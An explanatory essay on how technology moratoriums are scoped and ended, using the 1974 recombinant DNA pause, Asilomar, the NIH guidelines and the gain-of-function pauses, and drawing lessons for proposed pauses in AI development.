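# Indefinite and time-limited moratoriums on technologies, and what they imply for a pause in AI development

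## What a moratorium is and the ways one can end

A moratorium on a technology is a halt to some activity, such as a type of experiment or the construction of a type of power plant, that those who declare it say they may later lift. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a moratorium is usually called a "pause". Since the 1950s, scientists and governments have halted nuclear tests, gene splicing, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, human cloning, genetically modified crops and new nuclear power plants. Some of these halts ended within months or a few years, and others became lasting bans. The difference matters for AI because many supporters of a pause describe it as temporary, and some critics doubt that it would be.

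The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could let a debtor pay late. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define its modern sense as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". The two legal scholars compared twelve cases, from Antarctic mining to human cloning, to judge what a moratorium on deliberate climate modification might achieve. They found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases, so general statements about moratoriums, including theirs, rest on few cases.

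On their account, anyone who designs a moratorium has to decide its scope (the activities it covers and exempts), who adopts it, and whom it binds. Scientists who bind only themselves can rely on little except the disapproval of colleagues, while a government can withhold money or prosecute. The designer also needs an end rule, a stated or implied provision that decides when and how the halt stops. The halt can give way to a permanent prohibition, a full resumption, or a resumption under new limits. Whether it holds in the meantime depends partly on verification, the means by which outsiders can tell whether people are complying.

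### Bans, licences and slowdowns

A moratorium, unlike a ban, is meant to end. Josh Horton's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (SRM360, 2025) says that people ban an activity because they think it immoral or unacceptably risky, but suspend it to learn about its risks or to allow time for a bargain. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because the conditions for lifting a moratorium range from very easy, such as the passing of a few months, to so onerous or vague that nobody could meet them. Horton counts a moratorium at that extreme as a de facto ban. He also uses "de facto ban" for rules or funding limits that stop an activity without formally prohibiting it.

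Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), described some moratoriums as "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Herzog and Parson offer a reason for this usage. People who oppose an activity on principle would prefer a ban but often lack the votes for one. A moratorium lets them recruit allies who worry only about risk, and they can hope to extend it or turn it into a prohibition later. The same moratorium can therefore have some supporters who expect it to end and others who intend it to be permanent. The word "ban" is no more reliable. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* notes that measures called bans are rarely complete prohibitions.

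Unlike a moratorium, licensing and slowdowns allow the activity to go on. A licensing rule requires each developer or project to get permission, while a slowdown lets everyone continue at a reduced rate.

One bill can mix several of these. In September 2026, US Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar unveiled a bill, summarized in their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules. After the pause, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled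 Congress of the time. On the day the bill was unveiled, the heads of two leading AI companies made a weaker offer, telling the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Dates, conditions and open-ended halts

A time-limited moratorium expires on a stated date unless someone renews it. A conditional moratorium ends when a stated condition is met, such as the adoption of safety rules. An indefinite moratorium has neither a date nor a condition, though it need not last forever. Under these three rules, the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything, is either that the halt lapses or that it continues.

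Suppose a heavy delivery drone crashes into a busy street, and parliament bans all such drones from flying over cities from 1 January 2030. If the ban lasts two years, the drones can fly again on 1 January 2032, even if parliament has been deadlocked the whole time and no new safety rule exists. Opponents would need a majority in parliament to keep the drones grounded.

If the law runs until the aviation authority adopts a crash-safety standard, the drones stay grounded even if parliament is deadlocked. The authority might publish its standard in eight months, which would let flights resume sixteen months sooner than under the fixed date. It might also lose its budget and never publish. A law with no date and no standard has the same effect on its first day as the other two, but it grounds the drones until parliament passes a second law, so the manufacturers are the ones who need a majority.

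Herzog and Parson also list ending a halt through a decision procedure, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. A halt that can end only this way is nearly indefinite, since it continues until enough people choose to end it, although a scheduled vote at least requires people to reconsider it. Drafters can also combine rules. If they add a backstop date to a condition ("until the standard exists, or for three years at most"), the halt lapses by default instead of continuing.

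A moratorium's default doesn't settle what actually happens, and Cook-Deegan's history of US research funding contains a good example. Federal rules of the 1970s barred government money for research on in vitro fertilization unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board stopped operating in 1980, after the government diverted its budget to another commission. The requirement stayed in force but nobody could satisfy it, so a conditional halt became a de facto ban on federal funding. Officials did not reopen the question of funding such work until 1994, while privately funded clinics carried on throughout.

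The opposite happened from 1995, when Congress moved its restrictions on embryo research into the annual spending bills. Those bills expire every year, so the restrictions would now lapse unless Congress renewed them. Yet Cook-Deegan, writing two years later, judged that Congress plainly intended a permanent ban on funding, and he expected the same fight every year. Supporters of a halt with an expiry date have to win again each time it expires, but this may be easy where they have the votes.

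How easily a halt can be lifted also depends on who has the power to lift it. Cook-Deegan compared how three countries in the 1990s treated genetic changes that a patient's children would inherit. The US committee that reviewed gene therapy had said it would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes, and it could reverse this by announcing a new policy. Germany had made them a crime, so only its parliament could permit them. Britain's licensing authority for embryo research could not license them, or at best had a little room to interpret its statute. All three halts were open-ended, but the American one would have been far easier to lift.

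One argument for a halt with a fixed end date is that it gives researchers a reason to help build a system of regulation. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), some members of the President's Council on Bioethics proposed a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. They reasoned that scientists who wanted to do the research would have little motive to help with regulation unless something blocked their work. They also thought both sides could use the four years to gather evidence and persuade people. This reasoning seems right, but a conditional halt gives researchers an even stronger motive to help, since their work cannot restart until the rules exist. It also gives opponents of the research a motive to delay the rules.

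Most of the AI proposals so far lack a firm end date. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no maximum. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, so the halt would continue if Congress passed nothing. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill depends on a department that does not yet exist. A later Congress could prolong that pause by refusing to fund the department, much as the loss of a budget prolonged the halt on fertilization research.

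### What a pause in AI development would stop

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is a very large network of simple calculating units, and its abilities depend on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during a training run, which is the computation that produces or improves a model. The algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

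The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model by training it on selected examples and by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. They then build it into a product with filters, web access and other tools, release it, and keep updating it without repeating the pretraining. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

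Large training runs need so much computation that legislators can use it to set the scope of a rule. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill on audits and incident reporting, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A pause in AI development could use the same kind of threshold.

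Most versions of an AI pause would stop new frontier training runs and leave existing models in use. Casar told reporters that nobody would lose ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. His bill would also prohibit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

Defining what a pause covers has become harder. Until recently, most capability gains came from larger pretraining runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share to post-training and to extra computation while a model works on an answer. A pause on pretraining alone would allow both to continue. It would also allow distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads capabilities quickly. A pause that also covered post-training would stop routine updates to existing products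 unless its drafters exempted them.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than far exceeding it. The permanent part of the bill could therefore cover models that other people would place under the temporary part.

A moratorium's scope also affects what happens when it ends. If training stops while chip production and research on algorithms continue, developers accumulate unused capacity, called an overhang, which allows a jump in capability when training resumes.

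In AI policy, "moratorium" can also mean a freeze on AI regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

### Barnett's two groups and three routes

Matthew Barnett brought the history of moratoriums into the argument over AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). He wrote that, broadly speaking, moratoriums on technologies seem to be of two types: those that people quickly lift, and those that governments later write into law as indefinite bans.

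His examples of quickly lifted moratoriums were the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research (gene splicing) in 1974, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of codified moratoriums were the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and the moratoriums around the world on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. He thought it unclear whether governments would ever lift the codified bans, unless enforcement became infeasible.

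Barnett described three routes to an indefinite AI pause. Governments could write one into law, prompted by the kind of fear that human cloning arouses. They could declare a temporary pause and extend it, as he said Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when a three-month halt became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that the effect is the same as a ban. His example was nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%, and argued that it would probably do more harm than good.

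Barnett's "indefinite" covers more than pauses with no rule for ending. His estimate concerns legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with what would happen without them, and that have "no fixed, predictable expiration date". By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual work at under $25 for the equivalent of an hour's thought. A conditional pause can fit this description, because nobody can predict when the condition will be met. Barnett had such a case in mind, as he doubted that companies required to prove a system safe before release could do so within decades. So an advocate who asks for a pause "until AI is safe", and sincerely expects it to end, may be asking for what Barnett calls an indefinite pause.

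In the discussion below the essay, a critic replied that a moratorium could give way to permission for particular systems that experts had found safe, with permanent strict limits on everything else. Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means nobody builds the technology at all until the moratorium ends. The critic seems to have been describing a halt followed by licensing, and how one classifies that outcome affects the historical count. For example, Barnett lists the moratorium on recombinant DNA research as lifted, even though the research restarted in 1975 under strict guidelines.

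Some halts fit neither group well. The American restriction on funding embryo research was always formally temporary, but Congress kept renewing it. If many cases are like this, moratoriums have more possible outcomes than a quick end or a permanent ban. The bigger problem with Barnett's scheme is that it sorts moratoriums by how they turned out, which the people who declared them could not know. Predicting how an AI pause would turn out requires features that were visible when past moratoriums began, such as their scope, the rule for ending them and who could lift them, and some evidence that these features affected the outcome.

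## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

Barnett's first example of a quickly lifted moratorium is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. It is a good place to look for such features because the scientists who called it wrote down which experiments it covered and asked for a meeting to review it. The pause lasted seven months. The rules that replaced it covered more experiments than the pause had, and most researchers in the field worked under them until 1981.

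### Gene splicing and the experiment that caused alarm

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources in a test tube. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the usual procedure. A researcher starts with a vector, a small piece of DNA from a bacterium or virus that can copy itself inside a cell. Enzymes cut the vector open and cut up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog, leaving "sticky" ends that pair with one another. Another enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the combined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

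Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a culture dish cancerous. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that Berg and a graduate student planned to test whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, would take up SV40 genes. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that bacteria carrying tumor genes might infect laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, and called off the experiment in early 1972.

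Berg's restraint did not bind other scientists, and the technique soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described work with an enzyme that left sticky ends on the DNA it cut, and another participant remarked that they could now join any DNA they liked. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and it turned to Berg. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids, the small loops of bacterial DNA that serve as vectors. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up.

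### What the Berg letter covered

Berg's committee met for a day in April 1974. Some members were ready to urge a halt to a wide range of experiments, while others felt that any moratorium infringed on scientists' freedom to choose their own work. The members knew of no precedent for halting a type of experiment. The closest was a 1940 agreement under which physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan withheld their nuclear physics results.

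The committee published its recommendations in *Science* on 26 July 1974 as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The letter asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to vectors. It asked them only to weigh their plans carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. The committee had disagreed about these experiments, since they were much more numerous and varied in how risky they seemed. All other recombinant work could go on.

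The eleven scientists who signed included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique, and James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Several were giving up experiments their own laboratories could have done. The group wrote that its concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

The letter gave no end date, so the halt would continue by default, and it stated the condition for ending the halt in two ways. Near the beginning, scientists were to wait until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate methods to prevent the molecules from spreading. Near the end, they were to wait until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions", which is much easier to satisfy. The signers also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. They did not say that the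 meeting would end the halt, but it gave them a deadline for making some decision.

### Who kept the pause

Some people opposed the letter, but the National Library of Medicine states that scientists universally observed the moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what the episode might teach people preparing for risks from AI, reaches the same conclusion. The letter set up no inspections, so "universally observed" presumably means that no violation has come to light.

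The pause was fairly easy to keep because it covered only some experiments, people expected a review within months, and the field was small. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recalls "a very tiny number of people" doing such work. Funders and suppliers also helped. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments, a year after smallpox virus from a London laboratory had led to two deaths. One company that sold the enzymes used to cut DNA enclosed a notice telling buyers not to use them for the experiments named in the letter.

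This pressure would not have reached a secret military program. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program, and that members of the Soviet delegation at the 1975 meeting took part in it. He does not say that Soviet laboratories carried out the deferred experiments during those seven months, so this is not a known breach of the pause. But outsiders would probably not have found out if they had, so the claim of universal compliance applies only to open, civilian science.

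### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers among the 153 participants. Alex Capron, who attended, told NPR that scientists lined up for the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of.

Three working groups had prepared reports. The group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes by hazard and said nobody should do the most hazardous ones for the time being. The group on animal viruses thought work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumor viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and asked for more data before any recombinant work proceeded. The group on DNA from higher organisms adopted the plasmid group's classes. It added that mammal DNA was more dangerous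 to people than DNA from lower animals, because viruses move more easily between closely related species.

Some participants in the debate did not want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared this would make the moratorium permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Watson, who had changed his mind since signing the letter, heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

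Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when somebody proposed estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Participants had been arguing over whether to restart the research, and the proposal let them discuss how much protection each experiment needed. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, suggested breeding bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside a laboratory. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, gave the scientists another reason to accept rules by explaining that they could be liable for harm their work caused.

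The organizers were wary of a vote because they did not know how it would go, but Brenner forced one. The participants agreed that most work should resume, but that certain experiments should not go ahead even in the best facilities then available. Cohen and two Nobel laureates, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organizers' document, according to Grace.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required ordinary good practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating or smoking. Low-risk work required safety cabinets for any procedure likely to produce aerosols, and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. For moderate-risk work, researchers needed gloves, a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and weakened bacteria and vectors.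 High-risk work required air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air.

By the stricter wording in the 1974 letter, the pause ended early. According to the summary statement, the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants relied on containment instead, although the special bacteria they were counting on were still being developed. The scientists who had set the condition for ending the pause also helped decide when it had been met, and many of them were eager to get back to work.

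### The NIH guidelines

Asilomar's rules were voluntary and provisional. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, took sixteen months to replace them. Its advisory committee produced a draft in mid-1975 that many scientists thought too lax, and 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, then held a public hearing, which many scientists resented.

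Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by spring 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". This is probably the best available evidence of how long voluntary restraint could have lasted without firmer rules, and it suggests a year or two.

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and acknowledged in the announcement that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH, 1976). The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. They assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4 and, for work with *E. coli*, a level of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. A weakened strain could qualify for EK2 only if no more than about one in 100 million bacteria survived outside the laboratory.

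The table follows the main types of experiment through the three sets of rules.

| Experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allow in moderate or high containment | Prohibit if it could compromise use of the drug |
| Transferring toxin genes | Defer | Defer | Prohibit for the most potent toxins |
| Inserting animal virus DNA into bacteria | Defer | Allow most work in moderate containment | Prohibit for riskier viruses, otherwise allow with containment |
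| Inserting mammal DNA into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow in moderate containment with weakened hosts | Allow with containment |
| Using DNA from highly dangerous germs | Defer for animal viruses only | Defer | Prohibit |
| Growing more than 10 liters of cultures that make harmful products | No rule | Defer | Prohibit, with possible exceptions |
| Releasing altered organisms outdoors | No rule | No rule | Prohibit |

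Scientists could thus again do most of the virus work that the letter had asked them to defer, but they faced new limits on work it had not restricted. Whether the moratorium was "lifted" therefore depends on the row of the table.

Within six months, Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic germ. But NIH had included no procedure for amending the rules, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while NIH held hearings and its parent department reviewed the changes.

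The revised version took effect on 2 January 1979 and contained an amendment procedure. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), NIH lowered the containment requirements in January 1980 and again in November, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. NIH thus relaxed the rules three times in thirty months, after no relaxations in the previous thirty months, when there was no amendment procedure. The procedure was not the only reason, because scientists had by then reviewed the evidence at several workshops and public fear had faded. In 1982, after some members had proposed a voluntary code, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

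Others wanted a much longer halt. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, and at least one would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until a risk assessment was complete. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. In 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research. A separate lawsuit tried to block a study of the research's risks, which could have shown whether the restrictions were necessary. The court refused to block the study in March 1978.

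### The Cambridge moratorium

On 7 July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

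The vote did not satisfy the Boston chapter of Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), its members pointed out that the supposedly safer experiments went on with almost no physical barriers, so the public would be more exposed if NIH had misjudged them. They called for a national moratorium until there were democratic procedures for deciding such questions, a reassessment of the risks, and alternative techniques, conditions that could have taken a very long time to meet.

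The council extended its moratorium by three months, this time unanimously, partly because it wanted to see NIH's environmental impact statement. Strike reports in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the university scientists had agreed to the extension. Meanwhile, a review board of residents heard arguments from both sides twice a week for four months. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had experience in biology research; they included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. In December the board recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

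The council adopted the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted for it. The ordinance required EK2 bacteria for all P3 work and prohibited any experiment that NIH thought needed stronger containment than that, so the temporary halt became a ban for the most dangerous work. A city committee had to approve any experiment that NIH later moved to a lower containment level, so NIH's relaxations did not apply automatically in Cambridge. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

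### Asilomar as a model

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. Researchers paused their work before any accident had happened, and resumed it under rules that governments in several countries then built on. The National Library of Medicine credits the NIH guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as much freedom as possible. The scientists had their own interests in mind as well as the public's. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they did not regulate themselves.

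Historians have objected mostly to what the organizers left out. Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", because the organizers had excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, Susan Wright calls the conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She argues that the organizers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

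The guest list was narrow too. The organizers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People. When he couldn't attend, they turned down the younger researcher he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. Cobb adds that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California had taken out a secret patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the public had known, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

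Critics renewed the argument at the fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) accepts that self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run but argues that it has ultimately bred "reactive distrust". In an editorial summarized in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made scientists less able to consider public concerns around the world. Both claims are plausible but hard to test, because people have many other reasons to distrust biotechnology.

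The anniversary meeting is some evidence for keeping an agenda narrow. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss topics ranging from biological weapons to Indigenous communities' control of genetic resources. Cobb, who attended, reports that adopting a position on each theme soon proved unfeasible. The organizers instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. In 1975 the organizers had asked one limited question that a vote could settle, and they probably could not have ended the pause in four days otherwise.

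The scientists could have kept the agenda narrow without excluding the public, though. In Cambridge, a board of residents with no background in the field spent four months on much the same question and reached a conclusion close to the scientists' but somewhat stricter. This is only one city, and the council had asked the board mainly about hazards, but it is evidence against the fear that laypeople would simply have shut the research down.

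It is less clear what the scientists would have done if the danger had looked worse. Grace notes that they kept some experiments off limits. But they wanted to avoid regulation and continue their work, and many believed that nobody should constrain science. She doubts that a shared sense of moderate risk, without strong evidence, would necessarily have outweighed these motives.

### What the delay cost

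There seems to be no good estimate of how much research the pause delayed. The 1974 letter said that scientists would have to postpone, or possibly abandon, some worthwhile experiments. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, which seems right for the seven months before Asilomar.

Much of the delay came after Asilomar. Peterson dates the resumption of experiments to the guidelines of mid-1976, almost two years after the letter, whereas Grace treats Asilomar as the end of the moratorium. Some permitted work depended on weakened bacteria and vectors that did not exist yet, which may partly explain the delay. Singer reports that NIH had certified only three such combinations at the EK2 level by January 1977. Laboratories also had to pay for new equipment, and modifying Berg's laboratory had cost tens of thousands of dollars. Fredrickson called the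 period up to 1979 an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology".

The restrictions probably prevented little harm, since the research turned out to be fairly safe. Grace credits them with improving the safety habits of scientists who had never learned to handle germs. She also notes that the weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers had believed, so the precautions would have given less protection than expected if the organisms had been dangerous.

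## Pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2012 to 2026

Research that makes viruses more dangerous has been paused three times since 2012. Researchers stopped it themselves in 2012 for what they said would be 60 days, and the US government suspended funding for it in 2014 and 2025. The first two pauses ended without anyone having shown that the work was safe, and the third was probably still in force in late November 2026. Unlike the scientists who paused gene splicing in 1974, who did not know whether it was dangerous, virologists who alter bird flu start with a virus that has killed people. They and their critics therefore argue about how likely an escape is and whether the knowledge gained justifies the risk.

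### The ferret experiments of 2011

In biology, a "gain of function" is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often happen naturally, and scientists can also induce them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) explains. The dispute is about the small part of gain-of-function research that might produce a germ able to start a pandemic.

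The pauses began with research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Both used ferrets, because flu affects a ferret's airways much as it affects a person's.

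Fouchier's group gave the H5N1 virus a few chosen mutations and infected a ferret. They then took virus from that animal's nose, put it into a second ferret, and repeated the step ten times. In each ferret, the variants that multiplied best in the nose came to dominate the sample given to the next. By the end, the virus could pass through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Kawaoka's group put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, and this hybrid also spread through the air.

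The researchers argued that health agencies could now watch for the same mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines. Their critics replied that the two laboratories had made viruses that might cause a pandemic if they leaked, and that others could learn how to make them from a published paper. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended leaving the key details out of the papers. It reversed that recommendation the following March, and both papers appeared in 2012.

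### The 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* announcing a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks. Nobody could enforce the pause, but the signers included the heads of the laboratories best able to do the experiments.

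When the 60 days ran out in March, the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date, because a World Health Organization meeting in February had recommended a longer pause and most governments had not yet decided what rules they wanted. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. They said that laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, should wait until the US government had done the same.

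The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued its rules in February 2013. Officials would weigh the benefits and risks of any proposal likely to produce H5N1 that could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a page from ASPR, the department's office for health emergencies.

Although this moratorium was formally time-limited and would lapse by default, the researchers treated it as conditional. They were free to restart in March 2012, but only in the middle of a public argument about whether anyone should fund them. The end date of a voluntary pause is probably a weak guide to its length when the people keeping it depend on the goodwill of governments.

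### The funding pause of October 2014

The 2013 rules covered a single virus, but accidents soon drew attention to safety across laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July it disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. The same month, the government announced that workers had found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. These incidents made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not make mistakes, though none of them involved gain-of-function experiments.

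On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new and continuing federal funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause affected 18 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service, and 7 of them later received exemptions.

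The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. The biosecurity board commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The board finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The White House turned them into guidance for departments on 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. HHS adopted its own six-page framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

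The pause lasted 38 months. The board took about 20 months to study the question and make recommendations, and the government took the other 18 to turn them into a procedure.

### What ended the 2014 pause

Formally, the pause on HHS funding ended because HHS adopted a review process. Under the guidance of January 2017, as ASPR explains, any department that adopted a suitable process would meet the requirements for lifting its own pause. Departments did not have to make any finding about how dangerous the experiments were. Only HHS adopted such a process, so by this rule the pause on other departments' funding never ended. This had little practical effect, because no other department had reported funding this kind of research.

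People on several sides thought important questions were still open. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security center at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that he "would have liked to see if this framework was working as intended" before the moratorium ended. He said the framework lacked detail on how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits. Michael Osterholm, who had served on the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, believed researchers could do the work safely but worried about it going ahead before anyone had decided which results should stay secret.

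The three years of deliberation produced a framework that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a persistent critic of the ferret experiments, called "a small step forward." He thought it defined the most worrying research appropriately. The framework applied to any germ likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death, if researchers proposed to enhance either property. A panel from across HHS would judge each such project against eight criteria before the department funded it. One criterion was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

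So the government had agreed on which experiments to worry about and who should decide on them, and left the risk to be judged project by project. This is a reasonable way to end a pause when experts cannot settle the underlying dispute, but it means the end of the pause is little evidence that the danger had fallen.

### Four reviews

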